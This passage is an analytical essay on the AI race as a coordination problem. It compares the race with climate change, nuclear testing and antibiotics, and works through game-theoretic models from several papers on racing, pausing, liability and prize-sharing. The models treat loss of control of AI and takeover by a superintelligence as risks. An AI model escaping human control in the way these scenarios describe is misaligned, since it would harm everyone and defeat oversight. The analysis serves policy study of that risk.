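Free riding, however, explains only part of the temptation. Juvshik's example is a subway passenger who avoids paying the fare, wants everyone else to keep the trains running, and gains nothing by getting ahead of them. But a company that ignores a pause gains because its rivals have stopped. The Soviet Union gained in the same way when it prepared a series of tests during the moratorium.

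Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, which isn't quite right in the economists' sense because companies can refuse access to people who do not pay. The public good is the lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits people whether or not they helped reduce the risk.

### Whether cooperation gets easier with time

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that comparing AGI to climate change is misleading. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work. The essay ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two competing players and for humanity. Each cell below lists the ranks for player A, player B and humanity, in that order.

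| | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| **Only A holds back** | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **Only B holds back** | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| **Neither holds back** | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short term, climate change is a prisoner's dilemma. If country B holds back from polluting, country A gets a payoff of 4 by polluting and only 3 by holding back too. In the long term, it becomes a stag hunt. The damage makes a stable climate more valuable than anything a country could gain by polluting, so A does best by holding back if B does.

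According to the essay, no such change is likely for AGI. Overfishing eventually leaves nothing to catch, but using AI doesn't deplete its capabilities. Countries can negotiate over emissions for decades and respond to one another's behavior, whereas the first company or country to build AGI might secure its lead permanently. People can see a fishery collapse, but they may not see a rival's lead or the flaws in its safety work. Each player therefore still prefers winning alone to joint restraint, even though joint restraint is best for humanity.

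The essay is too optimistic about climate. More warming makes each additional ton more harmful, but that alone does not produce a stag hunt. A country that bears 12% of the harm from its emissions and saves $100 for each ton it emits will stop once the world's harm exceeds about $833 a ton, because its own share then exceeds $100. It will do so whether or not other countries stop. A country that bears a thousandth of the harm will continue until the figure reaches $100,000. To create a stag hunt, something must make restraint more attractive when others also restrain themselves, such as a club with tariffs. Visible damage does not seem to be enough, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2026 and UNEP's projections of warming rose. Cheap solar power has done more to slow emissions.

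The essay's case on AI partly depends on the assumption that the race is a single round, which it says holds only in the most pessimistic models. So far, developers have released one AI model after another and watched how their rivals responded. Some failures, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, have become public. The essay also acknowledges that a player gets the payoff of 4 for winning alone only if it can control what it has built. If racing makes that unlikely, the AGI race may be closer to a stag hunt too.

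Nuclear weapons offered a similar advantage to whoever was ahead, yet they became the subject of several treaties. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it might have no comparable answer to a rival that already controlled a superintelligence. Nuclear tests also produce shock waves and debris that other countries can detect. Governments had decades to build up their nuclear agreements, but they may have only years to do the same for AI.

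### Dasdan's Tragedy Index

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, puts a number on how hard cooperation is in each case. The calculation starts with ratings on five conditions:

- how many independent actors there are and how much they differ
- how much harm each actor's choice does to the others
- how strongly each actor is tempted to defect, whatever the others do
- how much everyone loses if all of them defect
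- how hard it is to enforce an agreement

A low rating scores 10, medium 100, high 1,000 and extreme 10,000. A condition that is absent scores 0. The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five scores, which means multiplying them together and taking the fifth root:

index = (*I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅)^(1/5)

Dasdan chose the geometric mean because cooperation fails in this way only when all five conditions hold. If any condition scores 0, the index is also 0.

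| | Actors | Harm to others | Temptation | Joint loss | Enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Nuclear security | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Antibiotics | Extreme | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 398 |

Since the scores are all powers of ten, we can check the index by averaging their exponents and raising 10 to that average. For AI, the exponents are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.6 and give an index of 3,981. For climate change and nuclear security, they average 3, which gives 1,000. For antibiotics, they average 2.6, which gives 398.

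These figures are correct, but a footnote contains an error. The AI row is about a future breakthrough such as AGI. In the footnote, Dasdan suggests four high ratings and one extreme rating for today's competition, with an index of about 1,000. The exponents for those ratings average 3.2, so the index should be 1,585.

The larger problem is that Dasdan's abstract overstates the result. It claims that governing transformative AI involves "orders-of-magnitude greater coordination difficulty" than climate change or nuclear weapons. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and AI's score is only about four times theirs. Even compared with antibiotics, AI's score is only one order of magnitude higher.

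The factor of four depends on how much each step on the rating scale multiplies the score. AI is rated three steps higher than climate change in total, two for temptation and one for enforcement. If each step doubled the score instead of multiplying it by ten, AI's index would be only 1.5 times that of climate change. For AI to lead by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude, each step would have to multiply the score by more than 2,000. Dasdan concedes that the choice of ten is "somewhat arbitrary" and says the index is more useful for comparing cases than for precise measurement.

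The ranking depends on the ratings, but not on the size of the steps. Dasdan gives AI a high rating for the number of actors, counting universities and open-source communities as well as the leading companies. If we count only the few developers that can build the strongest models, a low rating is reasonable, and the index falls to 1,585. Dasdan rates enforcement as extreme because developers can copy software and hide training, but the same paper suggests monitoring computing power could make verification partly possible. If we also lower the enforcement rating to high, AI's index is 1,000, the same as for climate change and nuclear security.

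The rating for temptation is also open to question. Dasdan argues that a hasty winner would probably lose control of its AI, so winning would be worse than nothing on average. If developers believed this, each would do better to hold back when its rivals did. Defecting would then not be the best choice in every case, so the condition would fail and the index would be 0. Dasdan accepts that developers may discount the danger, in which case the temptation remains.

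The ratings for the other cases are also debatable. Dasdan assumes that people always gain by using more antibiotics, while Porco and colleagues found that this depends on how resistance arises and spreads. The nuclear row covers whether countries arm themselves, so it has no score for atmospheric testing. Three governments mostly ended that testing even as they built more weapons.

Dasdan's comparison with arms control is more informative than the index. It lists features that helped governments limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but AI lacks. One is a substitute for the forbidden activity, like the underground tests that made the 1963 treaty acceptable. Another is a clear line between civilian and military uses, which AI lacks because the changes a company makes to improve a model for its customers can also make it more useful to an army.

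### The four cases side by side

| | Greenhouse gases | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Antibiotic overuse | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | Nearly 200 countries and their companies | Five countries, three of them responsible for most of the fallout | Billions of patients, along with doctors and farmers | A few companies and two leading states |
| **Gain to the actor** | Cheap energy | Better weapons | A possible cure, or faster-growing animals | Revenue and a lead over rivals |
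| **Gain from being ahead of others** | Small, mainly in trade | Large | Small, mainly in farming | Large |
| **Shared harm** | Warming | Radiation | Infections that drugs no longer cure | A chance of catastrophe, including loss of control |
| **What each act adds** | About the same warming per ton | A dose that depends on the size and place of the explosion | Usually little, occasionally a new resistant strain | Unknown, and dependent on what rivals do |
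| **What others can see** | Most emissions | Nearly every test | Use in about half of countries | Released models, but little of their training |
| **Substitute** | Solar and wind power | Underground tests | Vaccines and better diagnosis | None comparable, according to Dasdan |
| **Barrett's category** | Aggregate effort | Mutual restraint | Weakest link | Mutual restraint and single best effort, according to AI Impacts |

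## When the racer is also a victim

The owners of a coal company lose very little from each ton of carbon dioxide it emits, but the developers of an AI that killed everyone would die too. Some critics therefore argue that the AI race is not a commons problem, because a developer who understood the danger would stop out of self-interest. In their view, anyone who keeps racing must have misjudged the risk.

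AI developers could die in a catastrophe they caused, which gives them a stronger selfish reason for caution than polluters have. But a selfish developer would count only his own death. Suppose a chief executive wants to win so badly that he would accept a 1% chance of dying, and that racing raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. He races, because the added risk is only a tenth of what he would accept. For the world's eight billion people, his choice means eight million deaths on average. A government that cared equally about all its citizens would count more of those deaths, but the United States would still count only about 4% of them, because that is its share of the world's population.

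A selfish developer also ignores most of the good that AI does for others. A cure for a common cancer would be worth far more to patients than to the company whose AI found it. So the harm to others doesn't by itself prove that developers are moving too fast.

Developers have a reason to be careful if a disaster would kill them too, but competition weakens it. If a rival is about to build an equally dangerous AI, a developer may die whether or not he races, so racing adds little to his own risk. Such a developer would want rules that slow everyone down, which fits OpenAI's recent call for shared rules.

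### A game with a chance of catastrophe

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, answers two writers who doubt that rivals could agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the temptation to break a treaty and race to superintelligence would be too great. He cited the record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a much easier problem. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build the weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. A country without AGI could not retaliate against one that had it, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

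In the essay's game, sides A and B each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that keeps control of its AI gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*. But with probability *p* the winner loses control, and both sides get −*D*.

A side that races alone gets, on average,

(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

while its paused rival gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves each with −*pD*.

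If A knows that B will pause, A can get 0 by pausing too. Pausing is therefore better when racing alone pays less than 0, which happens when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (*W* = 1 and *D* = 9), the limit is 10%. The results for *p* = 5% are below, with A's listed first.

| *p* = 5% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
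| **A races** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 20%, it becomes a stag hunt.

| *p* = 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| **A races** | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A would now lose 1.0 on average by racing alone, so an agreement to pause could hold if each side trusted the other to keep it.

A needs less trust in B when the danger is greater. A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). This threshold is about 90% at *p* = 11% (just above the limit), 44% at *p* = 20%, and 11% at *p* = 50%.

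The 10% limit doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because it compares only racing alone with a joint pause. The essay correctly concludes that Ash's fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear does make a joint pause harder to reach. At *p* = 20%, increasing the harm of losing from 1 to 5 means A must be 71% sure that B will pause, up from 44%.

Ash's 50% limit is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers nine times as bad a conservative estimate and 99 times plausible, which would lower the limit to 1%. Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

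The ratio of *D* to *W* may be much lower for some decision-makers. One reader of the essay commented that building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. A leader who believed this might value winning as much as he feared catastrophe, and his limit would then be 50%.

### Tan's cancellation effect

Shared fate gives much less protection once a rival is already racing. If B is racing and *p* = 20%, A gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by pausing. Both figures include 1.8 of expected harm from catastrophe, because somebody builds the AI either way. The 0.8 difference is what A expects to lose by letting B win. If *D* were 9,000 instead of 9, both results would be about 1,800 lower, and racing would still be better by 0.8.

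Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying AGI. The leader pays a cost *K* to deploy it and gets its full value, *V*, if the AI is safe. The follower gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both lose *D*. With *p* again as the chance of catastrophe, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *K*

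follower: −*pD*

Each player would rather lead than follow whenever *V* is greater than *K*/(1 − *p*), which does not include *D*. But *V* must be greater than (*K* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*) for the leader to do better than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy an AI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had.

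Suppose *K* = 1 and *p* = 20%. The table shows how the two limits change when the catastrophe becomes ten times as bad.

| | *D* = 9 | *D* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Players rush to deploy if *V* is above | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Deployment is worth the risk to the leader if *V* is above | 3.5 | 23.75 |

If *V* = 2 and *D* = 9, the leader expects −1.2 and the follower −1.8. Each would rather be the leader, though both would be better off with no AGI, which would give each of them 0.

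The suicide region widens as the catastrophe grows because its upper limit rises while its lower limit stays the same. The players therefore deploy in the same circumstances as before, but deploying is a mistake in more of those circumstances.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. The limit for a first strike is then (*K* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*), the same as the upper limit in the AGI race. A more destructive war therefore makes a strike less attractive. The result for AGI depends on the assumption that a player who waits will face the catastrophe anyway. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way.

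For the same reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. That is true if the disaster only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But if it convinces them that a catastrophe is more likely, it also makes the prize look less certain. Raising *p* from 20% to 60% would double the lower limit, from 1.25 to 2.5.

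### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan suggests charging the leader, but not the follower, a liability *X* if the leader's AI turns out to be unsafe. The limit for rushing to deploy then becomes (*K* + *pX*)/(1 − *p*). In the example with *D* = 9, a liability of 9 would raise the limit from 1.25 to 3.5, the point at which deployment becomes worth the risk to the leader. Tan recommends a liability of twice *D*, or 18, because the catastrophe hurts both players. This would raise the limit to 5.75, where their combined gains match their combined losses.

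Even this sum leaves out everyone who is not in the race, which is about four fifths of the world's people if the players are the United States and China.

Nobody could collect the money after human extinction. Tan would therefore make developers deposit it before deployment. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Tan admits that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive. A smaller liability would still narrow the suicide region.

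The deposit could be smaller than Tan's formula implies. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the AI is unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. A certain loss of 3.6 gives the leader as much reason to hold back as a 20% chance of losing 18. But when *D* is the end of civilization, even a fifth of the sum is far too much for anyone to deposit.

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. If the loser gets a share *f*, the limit for rushing to deploy becomes

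*K*/[(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*f*)]

In the example, a share of 39% raises the limit to 5.75, as a liability of 18 does. With an equal split, the leader gains nothing by going first. Tan models such a deal on a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share extraordinary profits from AI.

Making the winner pay would be difficult. Tan assumes that the first player to build AGI will dominate the other, and a winner that powerful could keep the money. A share of the profits would also do little to reassure a country that feared military defeat.

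Tan expects verification to calm the race while AGI is still far off, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety research. Near the end, verification could intensify the race, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing.

### When a second racer adds risk

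The catastrophe term cancels only if the danger is the same with one racer as with two. Suppose that in the game with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, one racer creates a 20% chance of catastrophe and two create a 30% chance.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| **A races** | −1.0, −2.6 | −2.7, −2.7 |

If B races, A now gets −2.7 by racing and −2.6 by pausing. Racing still avoids the 0.8 loss A would expect from letting B win, but the added risk of 10 points lowers A's expected payoff by 0.9. A therefore pauses whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither races.

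With *p*₁ as the chance of catastrophe with one racer and *p*₂ as the chance with two, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival when

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D* > (1 − *p*₁)*W*

In this example, any added risk above 8.9 points is enough to deter A from racing. If *D* were 99, an added risk of 0.8 points would be enough. A worse catastrophe does therefore deter racing, because only the part of the danger that A cannot change cancels out.

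A second racer would probably add risk. In Tan's model, the chance of catastrophe is *p* = *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* measures how fast researchers learn. If *p* started at 20% and competition cut that time by a quarter, *p* would rise to about 30%. Tan's comparison of leader and follower leaves out this effect because it takes *p* as given when someone deploys.

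A second racer may also build a dangerous AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, but a commenter notes that pausing could be the only stable outcome if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. If two AIs each had an independent 20% chance of causing one, the combined risk would be 36%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative risks, such as those from misuse or the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

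A careful developer that overtakes a reckless one may reduce the danger. Nobody has measured how much risk a second racer adds, so the models can show only how much added risk would be enough to stop that developer from racing.

### What other models assume

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. It assumes that exactly one country will build AGI and that any acceleration imposes the same cost, *c*, on both.

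Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating alone is then worth 30% of the difference between 10 and 2, or 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2.4, and in a stag hunt, which the study calls a coordination game, if it is above 2.4.

If its rival is already accelerating, a country raises its chance from 20% to 50% by accelerating too. That gain is again worth 2.4, and the country bears *c* either way, so it accelerates however large *c* is. This is another form of Tan's cancellation effect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In this example, if accelerating too added a loss of more than 2.4, the country would do better to keep the normal pace even against an accelerating rival.

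They also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns on AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* = 1 and the countries choose their pace once, at the start. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation can hold when the normal pace earns at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1.4. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Even a difference of 0.16 may be unrealistic, since companies with stronger models usually earn more.

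Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against an American race to superintelligence from two assumptions often used to support it. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Spying might let China keep up, which would remove the need to attack, but then the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be disastrous for the country that built it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the AI could overthrow American democracy.

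They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Their paper also has an example in which the shared risk of extinction does not stop a state from building superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from waiting. If it considered domination only a tenth as bad as extinction, and thought China also had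 a 10% chance of losing control, waiting would be equivalent to a 3.8% chance of extinction and it would hold back.

The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic explosion and ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't expect states to think like Compton, but they argue that mutual restraint doesn't require them to.

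Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then make three changes:

- They lower the payoff from a joint race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war.
- They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because rivals could steal its AI or sabotage its data centers before it dominated them.
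- They raise the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own.

The result is a stag hunt. The greater risk in a joint race does not produce this result, because a side that races alone still gets 4, rather than the 3 it would get if both held back. Their case depends more on the benefits of cooperation and on doubts about how much the winner would gain. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously.

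In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a country whose rival races still does slightly better by racing too, scoring 1 instead of 0. But they take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic and point out that a country that starts racing can provoke the race it fears.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and cannot cause a catastrophe, but it may still win. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

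The formulas give these results for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty about the technology. The loss from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Cost of catastrophe | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

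A state that would suffer enough harm from a catastrophe may thus decide not to race even when its rival does, unlike in Tan's model. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, that state still has an 18% chance of winning safely, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12.3%. Joining the race therefore adds 2.7 percentage points to the risk.

In the model, a large lead can also cause the two states to choose differently. If the leading state would win 95% of the time when both pause, it can pause for almost any value of the cost of catastrophe. The weaker state still races unless that cost is above 3.9, because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning.

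Roussel and colleagues say the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These sources are weak evidence about the few leaders who would have to agree to a pause.

The models agree about more than their titles suggest.

| Model | Does it pay to pause if the rival pauses? | Does it pay to pause if the rival races? | Assumption that matters most |
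|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Yes, if *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*) | No | One racer is as dangerous as two |
| Tan | Not considered | No | Somebody will deploy AGI anyway |
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes, if *c* is high enough | No | Acceleration by one country costs as much as by both |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes | No | States want survival more than supremacy |
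| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Yes | No in their table, but they take no position | Cooperation pays well, and the winner may not dominate |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if catastrophe is bad enough | Yes, if it is worse still | A state that pauses may still win |

### When rivals disagree about the danger

These models mostly assume that both sides see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues note that countries would act differently if they perceived the danger differently, and Roussel and colleagues leave the question for later work.

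Suppose again that *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and a second racer adds no risk. A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and B thinks it is 20%. A races whatever B does. B would gladly join a pause, but it knows A's estimate and expects A to race. B therefore races too, because by its own estimate racing gives it −1.8 and holding back gives it −2.6.

One confident side is enough to start the race. B would still race if A privately agreed with it about the danger but B didn't know this. Leaders' statements about the risk can therefore matter as much as their beliefs.

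If B thinks a second racer would raise the danger of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, it pauses and A races alone. The danger then deters only the side that takes it seriously, so the more confident side builds the AI.

Rivals can also disagree about whose AI is safer. Tan sees this in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified their efforts partly by the danger of leaving the technology to others. A player who thinks its own AI is safer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the chances of catastrophe the player assigns to its rival's AI and to its own.

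In the earlier example with *K* = 1 and *D* = 9, suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. The premium is 0.9, and the player now rushes to deploy if AGI is worth more than 0.125, down from 1.25. If *D* were 20, the player would deploy even an AI worth nothing, just to keep its rival from going first. A worse catastrophe now speeds up the race instead of having no effect. Both players may reason this way, though at most one can have the safer AI.

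Disagreement also weakens liability. A developer that might have to pay 18 for an unsafe AI expects to pay 3.6 if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but only 0.9 if it thinks the chance is 5%. So the penalty is weakest for the developer that most underestimates the danger. A deposit that developers forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate avoids this problem, because the amount they lose does not depend on their estimate of the risk.

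## A prize that goes mostly to the winner

A country pays about the same to cut its emissions whether or not its neighbors cut theirs. For an AI developer, the cost of caution depends heavily on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win a prize worth $100 billion, and three extra months of safety testing would cost either of them $1 billion in lost sales. If both take the three months, each still has a 50% chance of winning and is $1 billion poorer. If only one does, and its chance of winning falls to 40%, it loses another $10 billion on average, so caution costs it eleven times as much. Countries that considered stopping nuclear tests while their rivals continued faced a similar penalty.

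*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this penalty from the ordinary commons problem. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has two reasons to move faster than would be best for the three together. It takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds, and arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize. The table shows what happens when one or both of these reasons are removed.

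| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but speed still helps it win | about 37 months | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the danger, but speed does not help it win | 55 months | 12% |
| All three follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for speed lowers the risk more than making developers count all the danger. The reward and the failure to count all the danger also reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives the prize three times as much weight.

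The prize doesn't have to be the industry's entire value. In Gan's model, the winner gets two thirds of it and each of the two losers gets a sixth. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to only 55%.

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for developers to devote that share to research, but not whether it matters that much to real developers.

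### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine how a prize for the winner affects safety. Their model has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
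4. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", the loss it suffers from the rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

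Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and their enmity is 0.6. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, and winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so B cuts its precautions. A then has to cut its own to stay ahead.

This ends when A's safety has fallen to 0.5. B could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A therefore builds the AI, with a 50% chance of disaster.

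In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to A's lead of 0.3.

| Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

As enmity approaches zero, even a tiny lead is enough for complete safety. A disaster would still be as bad for both teams, but B would no longer have a reason to take risks to stop A from winning. Tan's proposal to give the loser part of the prize would reduce enmity in this sense.

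Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have, and this average depends on what the teams know. The next table is for two teams and *μ* = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
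| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Even when enmity is low, the risk remains if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones, so a team that became more careful would often lose to a weaker and more reckless rival.

Teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. If capability matters twice as much as safety (*μ* = 2) and enmity is 1, the risk is 0% when teams have no such knowledge, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each knows every team's. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

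More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83% if the teams know one another's capabilities, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If they know nothing about capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 80%. A reckless team causes a disaster only if it wins, and it wins half the time with two teams but a fifth of the time with five.

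### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race more decisive if a small lead makes victory more likely. With a lead of 0.3 in the final score, a state has a 57% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 86% if it is 6 and more than 99% if it is 20.

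Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending increased, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project's cost had reached 0.4% of American GDP. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so the race's decisiveness was not the only change.

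Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they find they are far apart in capability and cut their precautions when they find they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own into orbit less than four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and a satellite launch carried little risk of global disaster.

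The effect of a wide gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in the same model makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high.

The loser's AI may also be able to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states then take fewer precautions, because each state's care protects it from only part of the danger. If the two contribute equally to the danger, have an enmity of 1 and do not know their capabilities, their safety levels can fall by half. In the previous section's models, a second dangerous AI deters racing. The results differ because players in those models can stay out of the race, whereas these states always race and choose only how carefully.

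A developer may want to know whether a rival has stopped development, as well as how capable that rival is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face this problem. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. With a moderate level of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first.

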